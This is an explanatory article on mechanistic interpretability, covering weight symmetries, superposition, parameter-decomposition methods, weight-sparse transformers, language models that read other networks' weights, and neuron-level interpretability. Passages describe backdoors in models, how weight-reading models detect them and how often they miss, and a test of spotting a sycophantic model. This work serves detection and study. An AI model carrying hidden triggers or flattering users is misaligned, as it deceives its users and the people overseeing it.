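# Understanding a Neural Network's Algorithm: Weights, Learned Patterns and Memorised Procedures

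## Weights, activations and levels of description

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and produces an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine what the network computes, and the largest language models have trillions of them. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes the details of the steps by hand. The procedure starts from random weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many thousands of times.

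Training therefore produces a working program but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find that explanation by examining the inside of a trained network. Unlike biologists, researchers in this field can measure every quantity exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part at will, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Even so, they mostly do not know how large models work, and they disagree about where in a network to look.

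### Four weights and an absolute value

Weights stay the same once training is over. An activation is a number the network computes from a particular input, so it changes from input to input. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function with a bend in it. Without the bend, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

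Two such neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x, that is, x without its minus sign:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network has two neurons, with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1. We can read the procedure from these weights. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with six neurons to compute the absolute values of three inputs. It learned the same arrangement, though some weights differed in size.

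Those sizes matter less than one might think. Take a second network:

0.25·ReLU(4x) + 2·ReLU(−0.5x)

The second network's weights are 4, −0.5, 0.25 and 2, none of which appears in the first network. For x = −3, the first neuron receives −12 and outputs 0, the second receives 1.5 and outputs 1.5, and doubling that gives 3, as in the first network. The two networks agree on every other x as well, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Multiplying a neuron's input weight by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 therefore leaves the result unchanged. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many sets of four weights implement this procedure. In every set, one input weight is positive and the other negative, both output weights are positive, and each neuron's two weights multiply to 1 if the sign is ignored. Someone who knew all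 four weights could specify the whole network, but couldn't explain it without noticing this relation among them.

Bigger networks have far more of this freedom to change weights without changing the output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts it for a ReLU layer as one free scaling factor per neuron, plus every possible ordering of the neurons, of which a layer of ten has 3,628,800. Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling does not work with S-shaped ones such as tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists a substitute for rescaling in that case, which is to flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.

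### Transformers

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, begins as the token's entry in a learned table. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

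Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. One kind, the attention layer, moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. A head scores the current token and the ones before it for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and adds a blend of information from those tokens, weighted by those proportions, to the current token's stream. Separate weights determine which tokens a head draws from and what information it copies.

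A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes its activation from the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then adding that activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Many recent models use a smoother function than ReLU and multiply its output by a second weighted sum of the inputs, but each neuron still produces a single number.

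The freedom in the weights extends to the residual stream. One could rotate the entire stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask what the 507th number in the stream means. It is at least sensible to ask what an MLP neuron means, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Attention heads have a similar freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that two of a head's weight matrices can change together without changing the relevance scores.

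### Features, superposition and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a picture contains a curve or whether a noun is plural. Often a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning the activations shift along a particular vector when the property is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A feature's direction may align with a single neuron or involve many.

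A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to store more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy models by training a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but it stored more when each was rarely active.

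For example, five feature directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A value of 1 along one direction then gives a reading of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along each of the two on the far side. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias pushes the 0.31s below zero so that ReLU removes them too. This fails when several features are active together, because the stray readings, called interference, add up, so the arrangement is useful only for features that rarely occur.

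Networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. The same team trained networks with 40 neurons to take the absolute values of 100 inputs, which would take 200 neurons by the straightforward method. When the inputs were mostly zero, the networks learned a useful approximation, and many of their neurons became polysemantic, responding to several unrelated inputs. That procedure can't be read from four weights. Researchers dispute whether the neurons of real language models are in superposition. The pressure towards superposition is more obvious in the residual stream. According to the 2021 transformer paper, halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

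To find out what a part of a network contributes, researchers commonly ablate it, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Switching off the second neuron in the absolute-value network leaves the output correct for every positive x but makes it 0 for every negative x. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated a much larger network, the open-weight language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most neurons seem to matter little on any given input. Ablation can show which neurons matter without showing how they work. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies stop after locating a neuron and don't specify what operation it performs.

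### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier. Even a complete map of the neurons and connections in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, did not explain how the worm behaves. Many of them use a framework from David Marr, a vision researcher who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates the levels with a cash register and recommends them for neural networks.

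| Level | Cash register | Absolute-value network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational: what is computed | Addition | \|x\| | The task, such as completing a sentence grammatically |
| Algorithmic: by what procedure, on what representations | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | Keep the positive side, flip the negative side, add | Features, and the rules that operate on them |
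| Implementation: in what material | Gears or silicon | Two neurons and their four weights | Weights, neurons, attention heads |

The levels are only loosely tied to one another. The two networks above differ in implementation but share a procedure. A third network, x + 2·ReLU(−x), also computes |x|, but it does so by keeping x and adding twice its size if x is negative. It needs one neuron and a copy of x carried along unchanged, much as a residual stream would carry it. All three networks give the same output for every input, so input-output tests cannot distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require more of an explanation than correct predictions. To be faithful in their sense, it must also match the network's activations at each step. "Keep x and add twice its size if x is negative" predicts the two-neuron network's outputs perfectly but is a false account of how that network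 works.

Marr argued for starting at a high level because someone who wants to understand bird flight should begin with aerodynamics, not the material of feathers. He et al. add the example of flocking, where studying one bird will never reveal a rule like "steer to the average heading of your neighbours". They still want all three levels, since knowing the material narrows down which procedures are possible. The sorting in the last column is also less tidy than it looks. A neuron belongs to the machinery, but if it reliably stands for one feature it also belongs to the middle level, and much of the disagreement over neurons is about how often that happens.

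### The full trace

Listing every multiplication and addition a network performed on an input, in order, always gives a correct explanation of its output. For the second absolute-value network and x = −3, the list takes a couple of lines and ends in 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grant that it passes every test they set for a valid mechanistic explanation: it concerns the model itself, refers to real parts, follows cause and effect without gaps, and could be shown wrong.

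The trace is still a poor explanation. In a network that uses 100 billion weights on each token, the trace for a single token runs to about 100 billion multiplications, too many for anyone to take in. Length is the lesser problem, though, because even the two-line trace explains little. It shows that −3 gives 3, but not what happens at 5 or why the answer is never negative. It also doesn't distinguish the details that matter from those that don't. The 4 and the 0.25 could have been 8 and 0.125 without changing any output. "Flip the sign if x is negative" covers every input and leaves such details out. The companion paper ranks simplicity among the most important virtues of an explanation, together with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and a long trace plainly isn't simple.

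A network's arithmetic is its algorithm only in a thin sense. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that, without some interpretation, one can only label the network's vectors "representations" and its run from input to output "the algorithm". These labels fill in Marr's middle level without explaining anything.

### Where the views divide

Everyone in the debate wants something better than the trace, but they disagree about what to build it from. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) consider weights a network's most natural components because a weight has the same direct effect in every context, though they stress that superposition makes weights hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for single neurons, which he thinks are mostly legible as they are.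 Others would explain the concepts and rules a network has learned, whichever weights encode them; Vilas and colleagues cite doubts that the most fine-grained accounts are computationally feasible for large models. Some suspect that there is often no compact algorithm to find, only many heuristics, which are narrow memorised rules that each help on some inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks learn genuine algorithms in at least some cases, but concede that models may fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics" in others. Four questions separate these views: what researchers learned about the right level from a network they have worked out completely, one trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces); whether stored facts and general procedures occupy separable parts of the weights; whether learned patterns have simple representations; and whether researchers can tell from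 activations if a model reasoned its way to an answer or made it up.

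## The case for reading the algorithm from the weights

Suppose someone ran the two-neuron absolute-value network on positive numbers only. The second neuron would output 0 every time, and from the activations alone the network would appear to copy its input. Anyone who looked at the second neuron's weights, −1 and 1, could work out what happens at −3 without testing it.

People who want to read the algorithm from the weights generalise from cases like this. They argue that the weights, together with the fixed nonlinear functions, are the computation itself, while activations are what it produced on the inputs someone chose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likens activations to a model's thoughts in *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of its own research, and argues that one can read a thought without learning what produced it.

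Reading the algorithm from the weights should let engineers make exact edits and predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that the popular activation methods struggle to support either. A transcoder, for example, replaces a layer with a wider and sparser substitute that gives roughly the same outputs. An explanation of the substitute doesn't tell an engineer which weights of the original to change, and the two may give different outputs on text unlike the text used to fit the substitute. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, add the case of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger in the input sets off. The weights behind the backdoor are always in the model file, but the activations that reveal it appear only when somebody feeds in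 the trigger, which an inspector usually doesn't know.

The idea goes back to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues began in the journal *Distill* in 2020. They read the weights between neurons in an image classifier. One neuron that detected cars had positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part, which amounts to the rule "windows above wheels". Reading a weight this way requires knowing what the neurons at both ends stand for, so the method fails where neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since tried to get around this by splitting an ordinary network's weights into better units than single entries, or by training networks whose single weights are readable.

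### Splitting the weights into simple parts

The most developed splitting method is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026. It treats each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which Braun and colleagues call subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far an input x points along a direction v and adds that multiple of a fixed vector u to the output, so it turns x into u(v·x).

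A matrix has many such splits. Take the one with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), acting on an input (x, y):

- Split A has one part that reads x + y and writes (2, 2), and one that reads x − y and writes (1, −1).
- Split B has one part that reads 3x + y and writes (1, 0), and one that reads x + 3y and writes (0, 1).

Both splits add up to the original matrix exactly, so the choice between them depends on the inputs. If the rest of the network only supplies multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), split A needs a single part for each input, because the other part outputs zero, while split B always needs both. If the inputs are multiples of (3, −1) and (−1, 3), split B needs one part and split A needs both. VPD searches for the split in which as few parts as possible matter on any one input. It may use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it handle features in superposition.

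VPD builds on two earlier methods from overlapping teams. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025) introduced the idea of splitting a network into sparsely used pieces that sum to its weights, but each piece was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) made the pieces rank-one and tested them with random ablations, and VPD adds an adversary.

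The procedure trains the subcomponents alongside a second network, the causal importance function, which takes in the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a number between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. To test these numbers, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask and compares the masked model's predictions with the original's. The mask may take any value between the subcomponent's importance and 1, so the lower the importance, the more the subcomponent can be weakened.

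Switching off every unimportant subcomponent at once would be simpler, but that test is too easy to pass. Two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one alone damages the output. Braun and colleagues also describe a way to cheat by inventing a subcomponent for each training example that happens to produce the right output, and marking it as the only important one for that example. With everything else off, the reconstruction is perfect, but the subcomponents form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Under VPD's test, the subcomponents invented for other examples are also partly on, and they ruin the output.

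There are far too many combinations of masks to try them all. VPD draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to do as much harm as possible. The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Explain each input with few subcomponents |
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | Make sure the unimportant parts are dispensable in typical combinations |
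| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the most harmful masks found | Make sure of the same in bad combinations |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Separate unrelated jobs that one rank-one matrix could combine |
| Remainder size | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the parts | Leave little unexplained |

VPD keeps the gap in the last row as an extra component, so the total always equals the original weights.

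### VPD on a small language model

Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on a public collection of text, then used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered at each token position.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
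|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. A model improves most early in training and only slightly after that, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in this column. With only the important subcomponents running, the model does about as well as it did after 12% of its training. That isn't bad by the field's standards, since the only comparable figure Braun and colleagues could find was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. But the short explanation still leaves out most of what the later training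 added.

The adversarial results are more worrying, because they show that removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents from the model ruins its predictions. Braun and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions no longer resembled the original's.

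It is unclear how much this matters. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack, because an adversary can add up accidental interference between unused parts until it changes the output, even if nothing like this happens when the model runs normally. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations a researcher would actually want to perform. That seems a fair standard for someone who wants to edit a model, but meeting it wouldn't show that VPD has found the network's true mechanisms, which was the reason for requiring that unused parts be removable in any combination.

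In the first comparison, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts when all four MLP layers were replaced. This held under three ways of counting those parts. But the comparison measured the model's final output, which favours VPD because it trains on that output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When both had matching objectives, VPD no longer did better on every measure, though it did perform better when the test differed from the training objective. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders. Extra capacity also left VPD's number of live subcomponents unchanged, whereas it caused transcoders to break broad features into narrower ones, a fault known as feature splitting.

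### What the parts do

The weight-based approach has the most to offer for attention, because an attention computation can be spread across several heads and activation methods have had trouble following it. To score an earlier token's relevance, a head combines a vector that one matrix computes for the current token with a vector that another matrix computes for the earlier one. In the second layer, Braun and colleagues found one subcomponent in each of these matrices that matters on almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Together, the two direct attention in several heads to the tokens just before the current one. Ablating the first subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the others barely changed it.

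They also traced some whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search for the smallest sufficient set of subcomponents found six, in two readable pathways. One carries something like femaleness from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by raising the probability of an object pronoun. When only these six were treated as important, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and a researcher could easily publish the circuit on the strength of that result.

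The adversarial test shows why that would be a mistake. When adversarial masks partly switched on the subcomponents outside the six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but other subcomponents are needed to suppress the competing predictions. A search that allowed for adversarial masks returned 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 under attack. Braun and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. They suspect that the same flaw affects much of the published work on circuits, since most of it includes no adversarial test. They also point out that their diagrams show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone.

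Braun and colleagues tested the promise of exact edits once. They picked a subcomponent that matters on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The model then began to turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit required no training and had the effect that the explanation of the subcomponent predicted.

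The manual edit was less impressive as a way to change the model. The team also trained small corrections to the same matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. A correction trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The team also acknowledges choosing a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. A manual edit is still useful when there are no labelled examples to train on, or when someone needs to know what the edit does, but there is no sign yet that understanding the weights gives cleaner edits than ordinary training.

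### Training networks with few weights

VPD looks for readable parts in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead kept most weights at zero throughout training, in extreme cases leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few places in the residual stream, so a model couldn't easily spread one behaviour over thousands of weights. The circuits they found for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models, where most weights are nonzero. Ablations confirmed that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for those tasks.

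A circuit explains only what its weights do for one task, but a weight may serve several tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model handles. They tested Gao's model, which writes Python code, and two small story-writing models from Drori, one sparse and one dense. They used the dense Pythia-70m as a further control.

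For each sampled weight, they ran the model with and without it and found the tokens where the predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions. One such function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then put it back in two ways:

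- Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight returns only where the function is true.
- Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight returns only where the function is false.

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it at "import" and "from" brings the rise down to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the rise down only to 0.00036, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a function that is always true would get a perfect score.

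A description can still fit by luck, so the final measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its description's average score on ten fresh samples of text clearly passes.

| Model | Same text | Fresh text, once | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
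| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, but this range matches none of the measures in the paper's results table, so the robust rates are safer to quote. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages, because it stayed the same with every language model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried as the describer, while the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points.

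Some of the descriptions are more detailed than a label for the whole neuron would be. One neuron in the code model fires on numbers and could be labelled "detects digits", but several of its nine nonzero input weights respond to numbers of different lengths, with separate weights for one, two and three digits. The method identifies when a weight matters, but not what it does there. The functions also use only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that depended on, say, whether a passage is about a person. This makes the rates something of a lower bound.

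VPD's developers would expect these results for dense models, since they never assumed that single entries of an ordinary weight matrix were the right units. Sparse training has a different drawback, which is that the networks it lets researchers explain are ones they built for that purpose, while the models people use are dense. Drori also argued in a 2026 post that sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful.

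### Language models that read weights

A neural network can have billions of weights, too many for a person to look through, but perhaps another network can look through them. Kabra and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight language model to take the weights of small transformers, about 2,000 each, as input in place of words and answer questions about those transformers. They first tried to teach it to carry out the small networks' computations, but on the MLP step its accuracy stuck at 45%, the same as if it ignored the weights and passed on the residual stream. When they had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the nonlinear functions to ordinary code, its accuracy rose to 99% on networks it hadn't seen.

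They then trained a version to spot harmless oddities in weights, such as dead neurons, and tested it on backdoors, which it had not been trained on. Given one network with a backdoor and one without, it ranked them correctly 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor and 81% of the time over four types. A hand-made statistic matched or beat it on the standard type but did worse than chance on a fainter version, where the trained reader still ranked 77% of pairs correctly. When set to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, however, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues think it detects statistical traces of a backdoor and doesn't work out the mechanism. Starting from the model that had learned to execute the weights made detection worse (73% instead of 81%), which also suggests that the reader didn't rely mainly on the algorithm.

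In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) showed that general-purpose models can do some of this without special training. Given a printout of the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly named the game without using any tools, and it was right for all four games tested. Astra was also asked to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model prone to getting stuck in loops. It changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on a standard test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

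Critics responded within days. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that Astra had repaired Qwen by writing Python programs, which is a different technique from reading printed numbers. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that the game networks came with labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", for each square of the board. Three lines of code turn the first layer's weights into a heat map of the board, and Goedecke thinks a person could recognise most of the games from it. A network can also be repaired without being understood. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Salloum and Ali used Astra's published logs to design a conventional optimisation method, which repaired the language model better and with fewer runs.

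Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a sharper test of the reading. He gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 for each classifier. Some had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes, and Claude identified the dataset with about 90% confidence. It had found a real pattern: the last layer treats the four vehicle classes differently from the six animal classes. Ahmed then shuffled the order of the outputs. Claude still found the group of four in its new position, but it labelled the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When he scrambled the weights within each layer, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Ahmed concludes that it was doing accurate local arithmetic and filling in the meaning from memory.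 Most of these tests were run only once, and he didn't test Astra.

The largest test so far, in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), gave Astra better tools. Astra could use Python and run each network up to 50 times, and it solved 83% of 1,461 problems about small networks. It solved all 448 problems that could be answered from the weights alone, such as finding the largest output a network can give over a range of inputs, but only 514 of the 742 (69%) that depended on how a network behaves on real data Astra hadn't seen. Astra can now do the arithmetic of the weights on networks this small, but it has trouble when it needs to know which inputs the network is meant for.

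### Weights without activations

That difficulty is the main objection to this approach. A subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, and these directions have meaning only because of the activations that lie along them. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) had two equally exact splits, and choosing between them required knowing its inputs. Takehi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. As Ahmed notes, Astra couldn't identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flatter its users), but it could once they gave it attention patterns.

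VPD already accounts for part of this, since its importance function takes in activations and learns from ordinary text. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) try to go further with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns features and weight components together. An encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, turns the activations at a token into a short list of active features. Each feature has its own rank-one weight component, which switches on exactly when the feature is active. Training requires the active features to be enough to rebuild the activations, and the components they switch on to be enough to rebuild the output of the weight matrix.

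The second demand also helps with large models. VPD judges a component by the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal has to travel back through many layers. ASPD computes its signal at the matrix itself. Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

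| Model | ASPD | VPD | Transcoder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 60% |

Edits showed a similar gap. When Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely tied to a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. For VPD the figure was 0.9, no better than random. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all of GPT-2 small and recovered the steps of a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. This circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of components from the weights suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John".

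VPD's developers never claimed that it worked on models this large, and a rival team, Cao and colleagues, ran it here, so its scores may not show it at its best. They did try a more lenient setting, but VPD still scored near chance on the two larger models. The transcoder results in the table's last column complicate the case for both sides. A transcoder is usually classed as an activation method, but Cao and colleagues show that it can be rewritten as a special case of their own scheme, and on Qwen it did slightly better than ASPD.

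ASPD also loses some of the advantages of working from weights. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unused ones be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition, ASPD does not require any component to represent the backdoor. VPD would have to include the backdoor's weights in a subcomponent or in the remainder, although its training would not distinguish them from other weights that the text never uses.

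## The case for single neurons as the units

VPD and ASPD have to train extra machinery before anyone can start reading a network, and the parts they find depend on how that training goes. Neurons need no extra training, because the network already computes one number for each neuron on every token. If most neurons did one recognisable thing, researchers could read a language model as the Circuits team read its car detector, by looking at which neurons connect to which. Few people in the field thought this possible after about 2020, but several researchers argued in October and November 2026 that it is.

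### A neuron in a current model

Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and many other current models use a type of MLP layer called SwiGLU, whose formula *Prox* (2026), a paper on making such layers faster, sets out. Each neuron in it has three sets of weights. Two of them, g (the gate) and u, read the residual stream x. The third, w, is the vector that the neuron writes. The neuron computes its activation as

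a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a·w to the stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Suppose u·x is 2. If g·x is 4, SiLU gives 3.93 and the neuron adds about 7.9w. If g·x is −4, SiLU gives −0.07 and the neuron adds only −0.14w, so the gate is practically closed. If the gate is open but u·x is −2, the neuron adds −7.9w, which pushes the stream in the opposite direction. A neuron can therefore do two different things, one for each sign of its activation, and researchers call these its two poles.

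A neuron's input weights determine when it fires and how strongly, while the vector w that it adds stays fixed, so Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, and a neuron adds its own whenever the context makes it fire.

A neuron's input weights, which determine what it detects, are often related to its output weights, which determine what it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the two in 12 models. They tend to point in the same direction in early layers, so the neuron adds more of what it detected, and in opposite directions in the last layers, so it removes some of it.

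### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The first problem with treating single neurons as the units was that some seemed to do several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

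*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for this observed polysemanticity. Two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but if a network represents one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. Superposition nevertheless became the leading explanation, and it made neurons look hopeless as units. If a network puts unrelated features on the same neuron only because they rarely interfere, knowing one feature that the neuron responds to doesn't help predict the others.

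Measurements from 2023 were just as discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons: representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Much of the field switched to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

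### Overgrown neurons

Cammarata helped produce the evidence against neurons. He found one of the key circuits with Chris Olah in 2019 and later started the OpenAI project. He now thinks he and much of the field misinterpreted what they saw.

Part of his case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier used in the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he added architectural improvements from later networks, without changing the size or the training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron. In his small versions, neurons instead covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a bigger network had a neuron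 for each kind.

The circuit from 2019 had seemed to show superposition directly. A car feature spread across a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

His own explanation for most of the remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related ones during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then extended to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but each was a small step from the one before. Superposition gives a different reason for triggers sharing a neuron. If he is right, the grouping reflects what the network learned, and there is nothing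 to untangle before treating the neuron as a unit.

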